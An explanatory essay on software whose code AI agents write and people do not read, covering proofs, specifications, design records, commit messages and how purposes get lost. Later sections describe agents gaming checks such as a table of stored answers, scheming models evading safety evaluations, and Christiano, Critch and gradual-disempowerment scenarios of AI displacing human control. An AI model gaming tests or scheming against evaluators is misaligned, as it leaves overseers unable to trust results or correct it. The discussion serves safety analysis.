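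The checker verified the proof, so the two researchers did not have to inspect it. They still had to plan it in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They also had to decide exactly what to prove. Their main theorem lists what the system may print when a user types certain commands. For example, if the user types `echo hello world`, the system may print "hello world" or one of several specified errors.

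The theorem does not require the system to print anything, so a kernel that froze on starting would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to check that it responded. The theorem also does not rule out one program reading another's private data. These limits are reasonable for a first proof, but a person who heard only that the kernel was "verified" would probably expect more.

Agents can't yet prove everything of this kind. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, gave agents 43 projects adapted from real software and asked them to write the code and the proofs. The best agent fully solved 27, and ten went unsolved by every agent tested. The Linux kernel is about 6,000 times as large as xv6. Most everyday programs also have no formal specification to prove them against. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) noted in February that nobody was formally verifying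 Claude's C compiler.

Specifications are also easy to get wrong. One rule in Vero's examples requires a newly opened bank account to have a balance of zero. On its own, that rule would allow a program to delete every other account whenever somebody opened a new one. Ye and colleagues reviewed all their specifications by hand and still missed several errors in them and in the reference code. They found these errors because agents could submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code violated it.

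A proof can leave out much of what a program is meant to do. According to *who watches the watchers*, ten agents built and proved a compression program called lean-zip without human help. Its central theorem, which de Moura (2026) prints in full in *Lean*, is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the data is smaller than about a gigabyte. The theorem doesn't cover the size of the compressed data, so it would also be true of a program that never made anything smaller.

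Someone later used Claude to test lean-zip with unusual inputs. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that 105 million runs found two bugs, both outside the verified code. This is good evidence that the verified code is reliable, and a good reason to check which parts of a program have been verified.

A proof that software meets the wrong specification can even guarantee the wrong result. If the clinic's specification requires one text for each appointment marked "confirmed" and none for any other, a proof would establish that patients who move their appointments never get a text. A proof of the pharmacy's 25-day rule would also have stayed valid after the packs grew. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) warns that agents can produce convincing evidence for incorrect software as easily as they can verify correct software. Its method protects the specifications and documents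 every remaining assumption, but people still have to judge whether the specifications are right.

### Making intent checkable

Shuvendu Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, studies intent formalisation, which means translating what a user informally wants into specifications a computer can check. These specifications can range from a few tests to a complete description in logic. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want to keep one copy of each number, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, or to remove every number that appears twice, giving 1, 3, 4.

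A system called TiCoder has a model write several versions of a program, finds an input on which they disagree, and shows the user a possible result to accept or reject. It uses the answer to eliminate some versions and keeps it as a test for the future. In a small study using short benchmark problems, 15 professional developers judged generated code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it.

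The clinic's manager could answer questions such as whether a patient who has moved an appointment to tomorrow should get a text today, without reading any code. However, TiCoder would present this question only if the versions of the code behaved differently in that case. If every version checked for the status "confirmed", they would all behave the same way and the manager would never learn of the problem.

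Lahiri acknowledges that only the user can finally say whether a specification is right, but a computer can still find some of the mistakes. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), Lahiri tests a specification on examples with known answers. The specification should accept the correct answers (soundness) and reject altered ones (completeness).

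This method found a fault in a specification that experts had rated "strong". The task was to find the elements that two lists share. The specification required everything in the result to appear in both lists, without repeats. It did not require the result to include every shared element, so an empty result would always have been acceptable.

Some tasks already have written rules precise enough to formalise. 3DGen, another system that Lahiri describes, has turned standards for 20 kinds of network message into formal descriptions. Other software then generates proved code from those descriptions. Engineers wrote the standards so that people working separately could build compatible programs. The clinic has no comparable rules for its appointments, and the manager may not have decided what should happen in every case.

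### Checking code against a specification

AI researchers sometimes call a task "crisp" if a computer can reliably check the answer and "fuzzy" if the check needs judgement. There is a good argument that checking real code against its specification is fuzzy. Coding looks crisp partly because programming contests have automatic scoring.

A specification for ordinary software leaves out much of what people want. It might require the clinic's reminders to be reliable and private, but not cover whether the program should send the details through a second company when a message fails, which would make delivery more reliable but less private. People may be unable to decide this until they see the design, so they can't fully check the code against a specification they wrote beforehand.

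Writing code also raises questions whose answers change the specification. A programmer who discovers the status "rescheduled" can ask about it. If an agent settles the question without telling anyone, its code may fit the wording of the specification but do something nobody at the clinic would have accepted. Asking the agent to document its choices helps, but somebody still has to check whether the document matches the code, because a document written by the same agent is not independent evidence.

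Supporters of unread code reply that agents can fix mistakes when they show up later, but this works only for mistakes that the tests, the AI judges or the users can detect. If an agent revises a program until the checks pass, nothing prompts it to correct what they miss, and it may come across their weaknesses, as it did with the table of stored answers. In SpecBench, further revision did not reliably shrink the gap, and sometimes widened it.

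On this argument, experts should keep reading the most important code until somebody shows that automatic checks can replace that reading. The argument is persuasive about the need for judgement but somewhat less persuasive about the need for reading. Anthropic's engineers missed the bugs behind its incidents, so reading is an unreliable check too. A receptionist's judgement about moved appointments would also be more useful than a programmer's.

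### A security-critical parser that its developer does not read

In *Software 2.0*, a developer argues the opposite from experience. The developer maintains ShellSyntaxTree, a program that splits typed computer commands into parts and identifies each one. The AI assistant Netclaw uses it to decide which commands it may run without asking a person, so a mistake could let through a command that nobody approved. Netclaw has thousands of active installations, yet the developer rarely reviews any of ShellSyntaxTree's code and once left an agent working on it for about two and a half days.

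The developer gives three reasons for trusting the agents. First, the task is narrow, since the program only has to describe a command's structure, not decide whether the command is safe, and it can refuse a command that is too complicated. Second, testing the program on thousands of real or realistic commands with known answers takes under a minute. Third, the developer also runs Netclaw, and so finds faults quickly and turns them into new test cases.

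These checks are strong, but they are not a proof. The original collection came from commands that AI assistants had run, which may not resemble those an attacker would invent. Users may also fail to notice a command that ran without their permission, whereas they will notice if Netclaw keeps asking about a harmless one.

The developer also still understands much of the software. They write the specifications, look for counterexamples in Netclaw's logs and judge whether the results are useful. In the terms used for the lift and the pharmacy, they know the requirement, the domain assumptions and the specification, but not the program. They don't recommend leaving the code unread for most software. Applications with user data and many outside connections are hard to check without a lot of effort, and in the post the developer advises people to read most of the code that agents write for them.

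So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Dividing a command into parts is a fairly crisp task because it usually has one right answer that somebody can record in advance, unlike deciding what a clinic owes a patient who has moved an appointment. Osmani adds that the right amount of reading depends on how hard it is to check unread code and to undo a failure that the checks miss. By that measure, a team could far more readily leave the code for a page layout unread than the code for a radiation machine.

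### Which understanding each substitute replaces

Reading code used to serve several purposes at once, and the substitutes take over different ones.

| Substitute | What people put in | What it can replace | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and scenarios | Examples and the results they expect | Tracing the code to see what it does in those cases | Think of the cases that matter |
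| Automated review | The proposed change and the code around it | Part of the search for faults | Supply facts about the users that the code doesn't contain |
| Written specification | A description in ordinary language | Reading code to learn what the program should do | Find out whether the code follows it |
| Formal proof | An exact specification and a model of the machine | Checking the code against that specification | Judge whether the specification and the model are right |
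| Intent formalisation | Answers to questions about examples | Some of the work of writing a specification | Notice the questions that nobody asked |

Most of these substitutes check the claim about the program, that P running on M meets S. A proof can settle that claim, while tests and reviews give partial evidence. If the checks are strong enough, people need to know much less about the code, and an agent can rewrite all of it without anyone needing to learn the new version.

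The claim that the specification will bring about what people want needs other evidence. The clinic could count missed appointments before and after it introduced the reminders, which would test the requirement without anyone having to read the code. But this would take months, and a modest improvement could hide the fact that some patients got no text. To find those patients, the clinic would have to look separately at people who had moved their appointments, which somebody would do only if they suspected a problem.

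Specifications, tests and proofs don't show people how a specification should change. Suppose a clinic's program texts patients, and a rule forbids the messages from naming the department. If the clinic switches from texts to phone calls, an agent can rewrite the program and the tests within the hour, but it can't tell from either whether the rule was meant to protect patients' privacy or to keep the messages short. If it was meant to protect privacy, it should apply to voicemail too.

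## Recording a system's purpose and recovering it later

Somebody at the clinic once knew why messages must not name the department. If the clinic didn't write down the reason when it made the rule, it now has to try to work it out from whatever evidence remains. Storey recommends recording reasons when decisions are made, but writing them down takes time, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter.

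### Decision records and tests that state a purpose

An architectural decision record is a short document about one important choice in a program's design. The programmer Michael Nygard popularised the format in 2011. A record usually gives the circumstances, the decision, its expected consequences and its status, and many teams add the alternatives they rejected. The pharmacy's record of its refill rule might read:

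```
Decision 14: No refill until 25 days after the last pack
Status: accepted
Context: Some patients are stockpiling tablets. We want nobody to
  gather more than 100 surplus tablets a year.
Decision: Refuse a refill until 25 days have passed.
Rejected: Asking patients how many tablets they have left. Staff
  have no time, and patients may not know.
Assumes: 30 tablets a pack, one tablet a day, no other source.
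Consequences: Before a long trip, a patient needs a pharmacist to
  override the rule.
```

A new pharmacist or a coding agent could use this entry to work out what to do about 90-tablet packs. The rejected alternative is also useful, because people can see the objection to it and propose it again only if that objection no longer holds. When a team changes a decision, it normally writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded, which preserves the earlier reasons.

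A decision record helps only if somebody opens it, whereas tests run automatically, so Storey also recommends tests that capture a purpose. An ordinary test of the refill rule checks that the program refuses a pack on day 24 and allows one on day 25. A test of its purpose could simulate a patient who collects every pack as early as possible for a year, and fail if the surplus exceeds 100 tablets. This test will fail the first time it runs after the larger packs arrive if it takes the pack size from the pharmacy's current stock list, but it will keep passing if a programmer typed in the number 30.

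### Instruction files and saved conversations

A coding agent often starts a job with no memory of earlier ones, so programmers keep standing instructions for it in files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), a study of how well agents follow these files, notes that developers update them as their guidance changes. People are fairly likely to notice an outdated instruction, since agents will act on it, while an outdated design document can go unread for years.

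The instruction "Never name the department in a message" is enough to control what an agent writes today. Adding "because somebody else may pick up the patient's phone" takes a few more words and lets a reader work out that the rule applies to voicemail too.

*Lore* (2026) proposes keeping such reasons and constraints in commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to each saved set of changes. It argues that these notes could lack detail in the past because people explained the background in meetings, reviews and hallway conversations. An agent that changes the code years later took no part in those conversations, but it can read the notes.

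People's conversations with agents also record their intent, though by accident. While correcting a draft, the clinic's manager might have typed, "Leave out the department, last year somebody's husband read one of these." That sentence explains the rule better than most documentation would. A saved conversation can also show that nobody made a decision. If the manager asked only for a text to every patient the day before their appointment, and the agent never mentioned moved appointments, a later reader knows that leaving those patients out was not the clinic's policy.

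Conversations with the agent are long and may contain patients' details that the clinic should not keep. They also mix what a person wanted with what the agent assumed, and a hasty reader could confuse the two. Storey lists using AI to help capture intent from meetings and conversations as an emerging practice, so people may soon create some of these records deliberately.

### Traceability in aviation software

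Developers of airliner software must be able to explain why their code exists. DO-178C, a 2011 standard that aviation authorities accept as a basis for approving software, requires them to link requirements to code for all but the least critical programs. The links run from the requirements for the aircraft's systems to high-level requirements for the software, then to low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and finally to the source code. An engineer can follow these links back from a line of code to the system requirement it helps meet.

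Some requirements, such as how often to read a sensor, have no parent because they arise during design. DO-178C calls these derived requirements. Developers must explain why each one exists and send it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. If the clinic worked this way, "text only confirmed appointments" would be a derived requirement, and somebody who knew how the clinic runs would have to review it.

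Developers also run tests based on the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. They then have to account for any code that the tests missed:

- If the tests are incomplete, they add more.
- If the code does something necessary that no requirement mentions, they correct the requirements.
- If the code is deliberately inactive, for example because it belongs to another version of the aircraft, they show that it cannot start by accident.
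- If no requirement explains the code, they remove it.

The standard's example of code without a requirement is old code that somebody kept by mistake after its requirements had gone. This fairly describes Power Peg, the trading function that caused Knight Capital's large losses in one morning.

Few people would do all this work for a text reminder. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, DO-178C sets 71 objectives, and 30 of them require a check by someone other than the author. To change the pharmacy's 25 days to 73 under such rules, a team would have to revise the requirements, the tests and the links between them, review each revision, and examine what else the change might affect.

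Agents could probably take over much of the clerical work, but they could also invent a requirement to justify any line of code that lacks one. The chain would look complete without recording anything that a person wanted. Even a genuine requirement shows only that somebody once wanted the code. The alignment function met a real need on Ariane 4, so links copied to Ariane 5 along with the code might not have revealed a problem.

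### How often commit messages give a reason

Most software has no such rules, and a commit message may be the only explanation that stays attached to the code. In *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) classified 1,597 human-written messages from five Java projects. About 56% described both the change and the reason for it, and 28% described only the change. The share with both ranged from 42% to 82% across projects. The researchers counted generously, accepting a link to a discussion as a reason and not requiring a reason where it was obvious, as in a spelling correction.

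In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) took 63 changes from the same collection and also read the linked discussions, reviews and code comments. They distinguished the goal of a change from the need for it. In one example, the goal is to add a function that accepts a custom status code, and the need is that existing tests can't check any successful response except the standard one.

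The records gave the goal for 61 of the 63 changes but the need for only 34. They mentioned alternatives developers had considered for nine changes, and constraints for none. The researchers did not have the projects' chats or mailing lists, where developers may have said more. Sometimes the need was recorded, but far from the change. A message in OkHttp, a networking library, read only "Dropping ALPN support". The reason, a fault in Android 4.4 that could crash programs, was in a code comment and two separate discussions.

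Tian and colleagues' 56% figure therefore depends on a fairly loose definition of "why". *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) found a similar pattern in 277 changes to skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for agents. About 76% of the messages stated what the change was meant to achieve, but only 15% described why it was necessary. Even when a message states a need, the need often concerns the code, such as a gap in the tests, and doesn't explain what people want the software for.

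People may leave reasons out of commit messages partly because their tools don't encourage including them. *Improving the Quality of Commit Messages in Students' Projects* (2023) reports that over 80% of the messages students wrote in the usual application gave no reason for the change. With a modified application, 76% of messages described both what changed and why, and the median length rose from four or five words to 16.

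### Reasons written by agents

Agents write longer commit messages than people do in the same projects, according to *Agent or Human?* (2026). In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) checked agents' messages with a classifier that Tian and colleagues had built to recognise messages that state both what changed and why. Averaged across types of task, the share of messages classified as stating both was 68% for Claude, 63% for Cursor, 57% for Devin, 41% for Copilot and 32% for Codex. Codex's share was only 19% for new features, which made up nearly half of its pull requests.

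*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) classed 70% of 2,823 messages by agents as good, but only 31% of those by Codex. The figure for people is 56%, though it comes from other projects. Agents as a group therefore do not seem clearly worse than people at including a reason. The data on agents end in August 2025, and current agents may differ.

It is harder to tell whether the stated reason is true. The clinic's agent could have written, "Send reminders only for confirmed appointments, to avoid texting patients who have cancelled." The classifier would probably accept this message because it describes the change and gives a sensible reason, but nobody at the clinic made that decision. People also invent reasons after the fact, but a person who made a decision at least had a reason they could remember. An agent's stated reason may come from the request, or the agent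 may have made it up to fit the code.

*Lore* reports that agents' commit messages typically only summarize the change. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents' messages matched the changes slightly better than people's did, with similarity scores of 0.72 and 0.68, but a message that merely restated the code would do well on that measure. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that agents may also produce misleading descriptions at scale, because they write them without human oversight. Agents could help by marking which reasons came from a person and which they inferred.

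### Working out a lost reason

If nobody recorded why the pharmacy refuses early refills, there are still clues. The code may treat patients who pay cash differently, which would suggest that the rule is about insurance. The version history shows who added the rule and what else changed that week, perhaps the format of the insurer's bills. Logs show which patients the program turns away. The pharmacist who asked for the rule may remember why, although people's memories of old decisions are unreliable, and they tend to give neater reasons than they had.

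AI systems can search such evidence quickly, but they are much better at describing a change than at finding the reason for it. In *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?*, Karan, Dhar and colleagues (2026) gave four models the code and message for each of 30 changes and asked them to identify the design decision behind it. They compared the answers with descriptions by the projects' developers.

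One of the researchers read all 60 answers from the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, and found that many described what had changed but not why. For a change to the database Cassandra, the model listed several techniques for handling a log but didn't mention that they were meant to make the log faster. Giving the model examples of well-written decisions made its answers shorter but did not add the missing reasons. Karan and colleagues expect this weakness to persist in better models, because the reason usually isn't in the commit. That seems right for a model that is given only the commit, but an agent can also search a project's discussions.

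Sun and colleagues built Argus, a tool that searches a project's records for sentences giving the goal of a change, the need for it or an alternative to it. Argus found 93% of these sentences, but only 51% of the sentences it picked out were relevant. Twelve programmers found its summaries useful for understanding unfamiliar changes. However, the records for 29 of the 63 changes did not include the need for the change, so no tool could have found it there.

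When no one recorded the reason for a design decision, a model can still suggest one. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou and Li, 2025) compares the reasons five models gave for design decisions in 100 real cases with the reasons human experts gave. The models reproduced 63% to 72% of the experts' reasons, but only about 27% of the models' reasons matched an expert's. For every ten reasons the experts gave, a model typically offered about 25, of which six or seven matched.

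The other reasons may still be good ones, since a model may think of advantages that the experts overlooked. But a sound argument may not have influenced anybody. If asked about the 25-day rule, an agent might well answer that it stops patients from stockpiling tablets. However fluently it was worded, that answer would be true at only one of the two pharmacies described earlier. The other pharmacy has identical code, but its rule exists because of the insurer.

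Explanations of mechanism are easier to test than explanations of purpose. If an agent says that the program refuses a refill on day 24, anyone can request one that day and see whether it does.

### The repair of Voyager 1

On 14 November 2023, Voyager 1, a probe NASA launched in 1977, stopped sending readable data. The fault was in the flight data subsystem, a computer that packages measurements for transmission to Earth. NASA explained in *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer* that solving such problems often means consulting documents written decades ago by engineers who did not anticipate today's problems.

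According to *Termination Shock* (Roeder, 2024), the Voyager mission's staff had shrunk from hundreds to about a dozen, many of them part-time. None was a flight-software engineer, and nobody remembered the source code in detail. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory therefore assembled a team of specialists, including at least two people who came out of retirement. They searched an archive of requirements books from 1977, circuit diagrams, memos and thousands of pages of handwritten notes. In the notes they found the instructions for one tiny test program, and a typewritten copy made them more confident that the instructions were right.

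The old memos also showed that earlier engineers had been afraid to bypass the software and write directly into the computer's memory. The new team saw no alternative. In early March 2024 it used a direct memory-writing command, called a "poke", to make the probe send back its memory contents, according to NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution*. The engineers compared these with a copy saved before the fault and traced the damage to a single failed chip.

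No other part of the memory had room for all the lost code, so two engineers, aged 70 and 28, divided it into pieces. They stored the pieces wherever there was space and corrected the references to their old locations. The team sent the first part on 18 April. Signals take about 22½ hours each way, so NASA learned on 20 April that the first part had worked.

The repair is good evidence against Naur's claim that nobody can revive a program from its documentation, but it isn't conclusive because veterans of the mission helped. The first usable data came back only after five months, although the computer's memory holds just 16 kilobytes, less than the text of Roeder's article. Suzanne Dodd, the project manager, told Roeder that "you can't capture everything that you've learnt".

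But the team only had to find out how the computer worked. Everyone knew it was supposed to package data and send it to Earth, and would recognise readable data when it arrived. If the engineers had also been unsure which measurements anyone wanted, or why, they could not have found out by getting the computer to work.

### How Meta removes code without asking why it exists

Sometimes people can ignore why code was written and check only whether anything still needs it. Meta does this with a system called SCARF. *Automating product deprecation* (Meta, 2023) describes the system using the example of Moments, a photo-sharing app that Meta launched in 2015 and shut down in 2019. Code left over from such products is a burden even if it does no harm. Norman (2023) points out on Google's testing blog that computers keep running its tests.

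SCARF first maps which pieces of code refer to each other, then adds records of what people and programs use. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) gives the example of a web page whose address is still in a list, so its code appears to be in use. If the logs contain no requests for the page, SCARF can delete the address and the code behind it. Engineers review most deletions, but in some programming languages Meta trusts the analysis enough to merge them automatically.

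For stored data, Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) describes a more cautious procedure. SCARF notifies the team responsible, waits, and then blocks all access to the data to rehearse the deletion. If nothing goes wrong, it deletes the data after a further wait, even if no one has acknowledged the notice.

According to Meta's posts, SCARF deleted more than 100 million lines of code in five years, but the abstract of *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) appears to give a figure of 104 million for a single year. Either way, few companies could have had people investigate the reason for every line. Some mistaken deletions reached the live service, typically because the code was used in a way that SCARF did not yet track.

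This approach works well when usage shows whether something is still needed and somebody notices if it is removed. The refill rule meets neither condition. The program applies the rule to every request, so SCARF would keep it even after the insurer had dropped the limit it was for. If the pharmacy switched the rule off for a month as a rehearsal, no program would fail and hardly any patients would complain. Patients who were stockpiling tablets would have the least reason to.

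Code that people rarely need is another difficulty. Meta concludes that if a feature serves an event that happens once every few years, it is usually better to delete the feature and build a new one next time. That is reasonable for a social network, but Ariane 4's launch team used the rocket's quick-restart feature only once, and could not have built a new one in the last seconds of a countdown. Meta also leaves some cases to people. When to remove a retired product's page that still gets one request a day, for example, is "ultimately a business decision".

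### Understanding on demand

Storey reports that the practitioners who expect to reconstruct whatever they need to know also argue that it doesn't matter how a system came to be the way it is. Agents have made this position more reasonable, and a team that records every decision will write a lot that nobody reads.

Storey worries that teams will use AI to produce the documents as well as the code. The documents would give the appearance of understanding, making it harder for the team to notice that nobody understands the system. Storey cites Shaw and Nave, who found that adopting AI answers with little scrutiny makes people more confident even when the answers are wrong. People who feel they understand a system have less reason to ask about it.

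This warning applies more to explanations that an agent derives from the code than to records of what people said. A guide generated from the clinic's code would repeat the code's faults, but a generated summary of the manager's conversation could preserve the actual reason for leaving out the department, even if nobody read it for ten years. Most of the people who repaired Voyager had not written the memos they relied on, and had probably never seen them before the fault.

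Those who expect understanding on demand therefore have good grounds for expecting to learn how software works, but much weaker grounds for expecting to learn why it was changed. If nobody recorded or remembers why a change was needed, an agent can only guess.

A guess about a rule's purpose can still be useful if people treat it as a guess. A pharmacist who cannot discover why the 25-day rule exists can decide whether the pharmacy wants such a rule now, but the forgotten reason may still apply. An agent's long list of possible reasons would be a reasonable checklist of what might go wrong without the rule, even though most of them never occurred to whoever made it. The pharmacist could ask the insurer about its limits, look for patients who collect more medication than they take, and then record why the pharmacy kept or dropped the rule.

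## Whether losing track of purpose is a separate safety concern

A pharmacist who can't explain a rule at least knows that a reason is missing. It is worse if the program runs, its tests pass and no one remembers what they wanted from it, because then nobody thinks to ask. Losing track of purpose in this way could be a separate safety problem or part of a better-known one. If it is only a failure to understand code, better explanations of code should solve it. If it is misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues something other than what people want, it should disappear once AI systems reliably do what people want.

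The argument that it is a separate problem has three premises:

1. People can correct a system only if they have a standard to compare it with.
2. The standard for a whole system is what people want it for. A specification is a standard for the code, but to find a mistake in the specification people have to compare it with the purpose.
3. If nobody knows the purpose, nobody will notice when the system stops serving it, even if the code has no bugs and the agents that wrote it were honest.

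The premise that nobody will notice is too strong. A relative who found thousands of tablets in a patient's home would see a problem without knowing about the 25-day rule. People also don't need to know the original purpose if they can say what they want now. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the fault goes unnoticed until it hurts somebody who recognises the harm and can reach a person able to fix it, which might take years at a pharmacy.

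### Losing purpose and losing mechanism

Cases from the history of software fall into all four combinations of what people know:

| | People know the purpose | Nobody knows the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **People know the mechanism** | The ext4 file system in the Linux kernel | The pharmacy program, after the pharmacist leaves and a contractor translates it line by line |
| **Nobody knows the mechanism** | Space Cadet Pinball at Microsoft | The student project in Storey's course, by her later account |

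Some cases are poor examples of losing track of purpose. Ariane 5's alignment function is close to the contractor's case, because engineers had analysed its variables in detail but reviewers did not consider what it might do in flight. However, somebody could have looked up the reason for the function. Knight Capital's programmers knew that Power Peg was obsolete, so they mainly lacked knowledge of the mechanism.

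People can know how a program works and still lose track of what it is for. Two pharmacies can run identical code for different reasons, and Microsoft's developers had trouble finding out why code existed even though they could read all of it. Nobody knows how often this happens to a whole system, and the experiments on generated code hardly tested it.

Losing track of purpose can cause harm without a misaligned AI, since people wrote the software that destroyed Ariane 5. An obedient agent told only to keep the 25-day rule working would do so even after the packs tripled in size. Whether this is a separate problem from misalignment depends on what "aligned" means. It is separate if an aligned agent is one that follows instructions honestly. But if an aligned agent must work out what the pharmacy really wants and ask when unsure, almost any departure from that purpose counts as a failure of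 alignment or ability, and the separation is mostly a matter of definition.

Losing track of a system's purpose and losing track of its mechanism need partly different remedies. An agent's explanation or a formal proof can restore people's knowledge of the mechanism. To restore their knowledge of the purpose, somebody has to ask the people who want the system, record their answers and check the system's effects in the world. Training agents to be honest would make their reports more reliable, but an honest agent still can't supply a reason that nobody recorded or remembers. Some measures, such as making a named person responsible for each part of a system, help with both problems.

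### Warnings from Wiener to gradual disempowerment

The worry that human purposes could drop out of automated systems is much older than coding agents. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people might in principle be able to understand everything a machine does but still understand it too late. Programs that learned to play draughts could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener thought that such automation leaves designers without an effective understanding of how a machine reaches its conclusions, or of the "real tactical intentions" behind many of its operations.

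In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsellable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener argued that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

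Wiener's factory owner remembers what the factory is for but misstates the purpose, asking for bottles when the goal is money. Wiener's explanation of why the owner can't correct this mistake also applies to forgotten purposes. People use feedback to correct their actions, and Wiener compared an operator who lacks information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because they can't sense the position of their own body. An operator who has forgotten the purpose may get all the readings but have no goal to compare them with.

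Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a slower failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing the number of reported crimes. To actually prevent crime, people have to understand what they are doing and why it should help. Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to reach, and Christiano expects those goals to displace the ones they stand for. A police force might reduce complaints by suppressing them. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures, but eventually this job becomes too complicated and they automate it too, with another measurable target. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they do get richer for a time.

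In this scenario people may still know what they want from the police, but that knowledge has less and less influence on what the police do, and much of the evidence of a problem disappears. The outcome is far from certain, because organisations have always chased measurable targets, and voters, courts and reporters have often caught the worst results. Christiano presents the scenario as a consequence of failing to solve "intent alignment", which is roughly the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want, so the scenario is a poor precedent for treating the loss of purpose as separate from misalignment.

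Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is more relevant to unread code because one version of its story begins with coding assistants. Engineers let the assistants manage their projects and so automate nearly all of their own work. Companies that resist automating lose business. One company then builds an assistant that decides what to build next and instructs the coding assistants. Within a few years, most of these companies have no human workers and trade largely with each other, in what Critch calls a production web.

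In Critch's scenario, even the companies' board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Auditors learn little, because the companies have stopped using human currencies and leave no paper trail. By the time people are sure which it is, they depend too heavily on the companies to stop them, and the companies use up the land, water and air that people need. Critch blames competitive pressure, which would lead to the same outcome whether engineers or managers lost their jobs first.

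The board members are a clear example of people who own a system they can no longer judge. However, the story also includes misaligned AI, because Critch's companies have opaque objectives that turn out to conflict with human survival. If each company's AI did what its shareholders wanted, it is hard to say at which step the shareholders would let it destroy their drinking water. It might still happen, because companies can each serve their owners well and still ruin something they share, as fishing fleets have done.

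*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, applies a similar idea to economies, states and culture. It argues that these systems serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces that work and cooperation, the pressure to serve people weakens, and people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power.

That is a loss of leverage more than of knowledge, since citizens might know exactly what a benefits office is for and still be unable to make it help them. But the same change can cause both losses. When an office replaces its staff with AI agents, it may lose the people who knew the reasons for its rules and could have refused to apply them where they made no sense.

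### Unread code at AI laboratories

AI laboratories are a more immediate case than any of these scenarios, because their staff use agents' code to train and test the next models. When most software fails to serve its purpose, the effects eventually become visible, such as missed appointments or surplus tablets. But a faulty evaluation (a test of how a model behaves) may produce only a wrong number that looks much like a right one.

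Suppose researchers want to know whether a model lies to its users, and an agent writes an evaluation that asks the model factual questions. A model that knows more facts gets a higher score, whether or not it would lie about them. The code has no bugs, and the agent describes it accurately. Only someone who remembers that the researchers wanted to learn about lying can see the problem. Bodkin and colleagues point out that mistakes in research code can affect the finished model, where a laboratory may be unable to detect them, or to correct them without retraining.

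*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains why people might not correct such mistakes in time. It examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents does much of the research needed to show that the next generation is safe. The final product is an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The paper assumes that the agents doing the research aren't scheming either, though they may still cut corners.

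Much of this research consists of fuzzy tasks, and on some of them human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding what an experiment shows. Researchers can't give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much they can infer from the results about the model they care about.

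Combining results that share a weakness is also difficult. Suppose each of ten studies has a one in five chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false and makes them all wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%.

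Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents' mistakes to be harder to spot than people's. Developers train agents to produce work that human judges approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal the test to the model being tested.

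In many sciences, later work corrects such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Alignment researchers can't safely wait for later work to correct their errors, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a laboratory to deploy a dangerous model before anybody finds the mistake.

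This is an argument, not an experimental finding, and it depends little on forgetting. Researchers could know exactly what an honesty test is for and still misjudge what it shows. But when people have forgotten what something is for, the usual fallback is that somebody will feel the harm and complain, and the argument gives reason to rely on that less.

Researchers could also know less about purposes as agents take over more of the work. Today people generally choose the measures that agents try to improve. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start inventing the measures too, while people act like a funding body. A researcher who didn't choose a measure would then depend on the agents to explain what it stands for, and any flaw in it would affect all later work aimed at improving the score.

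### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask how much a person must understand to meaningfully oversee an AI system. They call this minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, and it depends on the person's role. Someone above the threshold can challenge an answer that merely sounds right, reconstruct the reasoning when something goes wrong, and recognise when to stop and ask for help. Someone below it may still approve every decision but can't tell good ones from bad ones, which Lin and colleagues call empty oversight.

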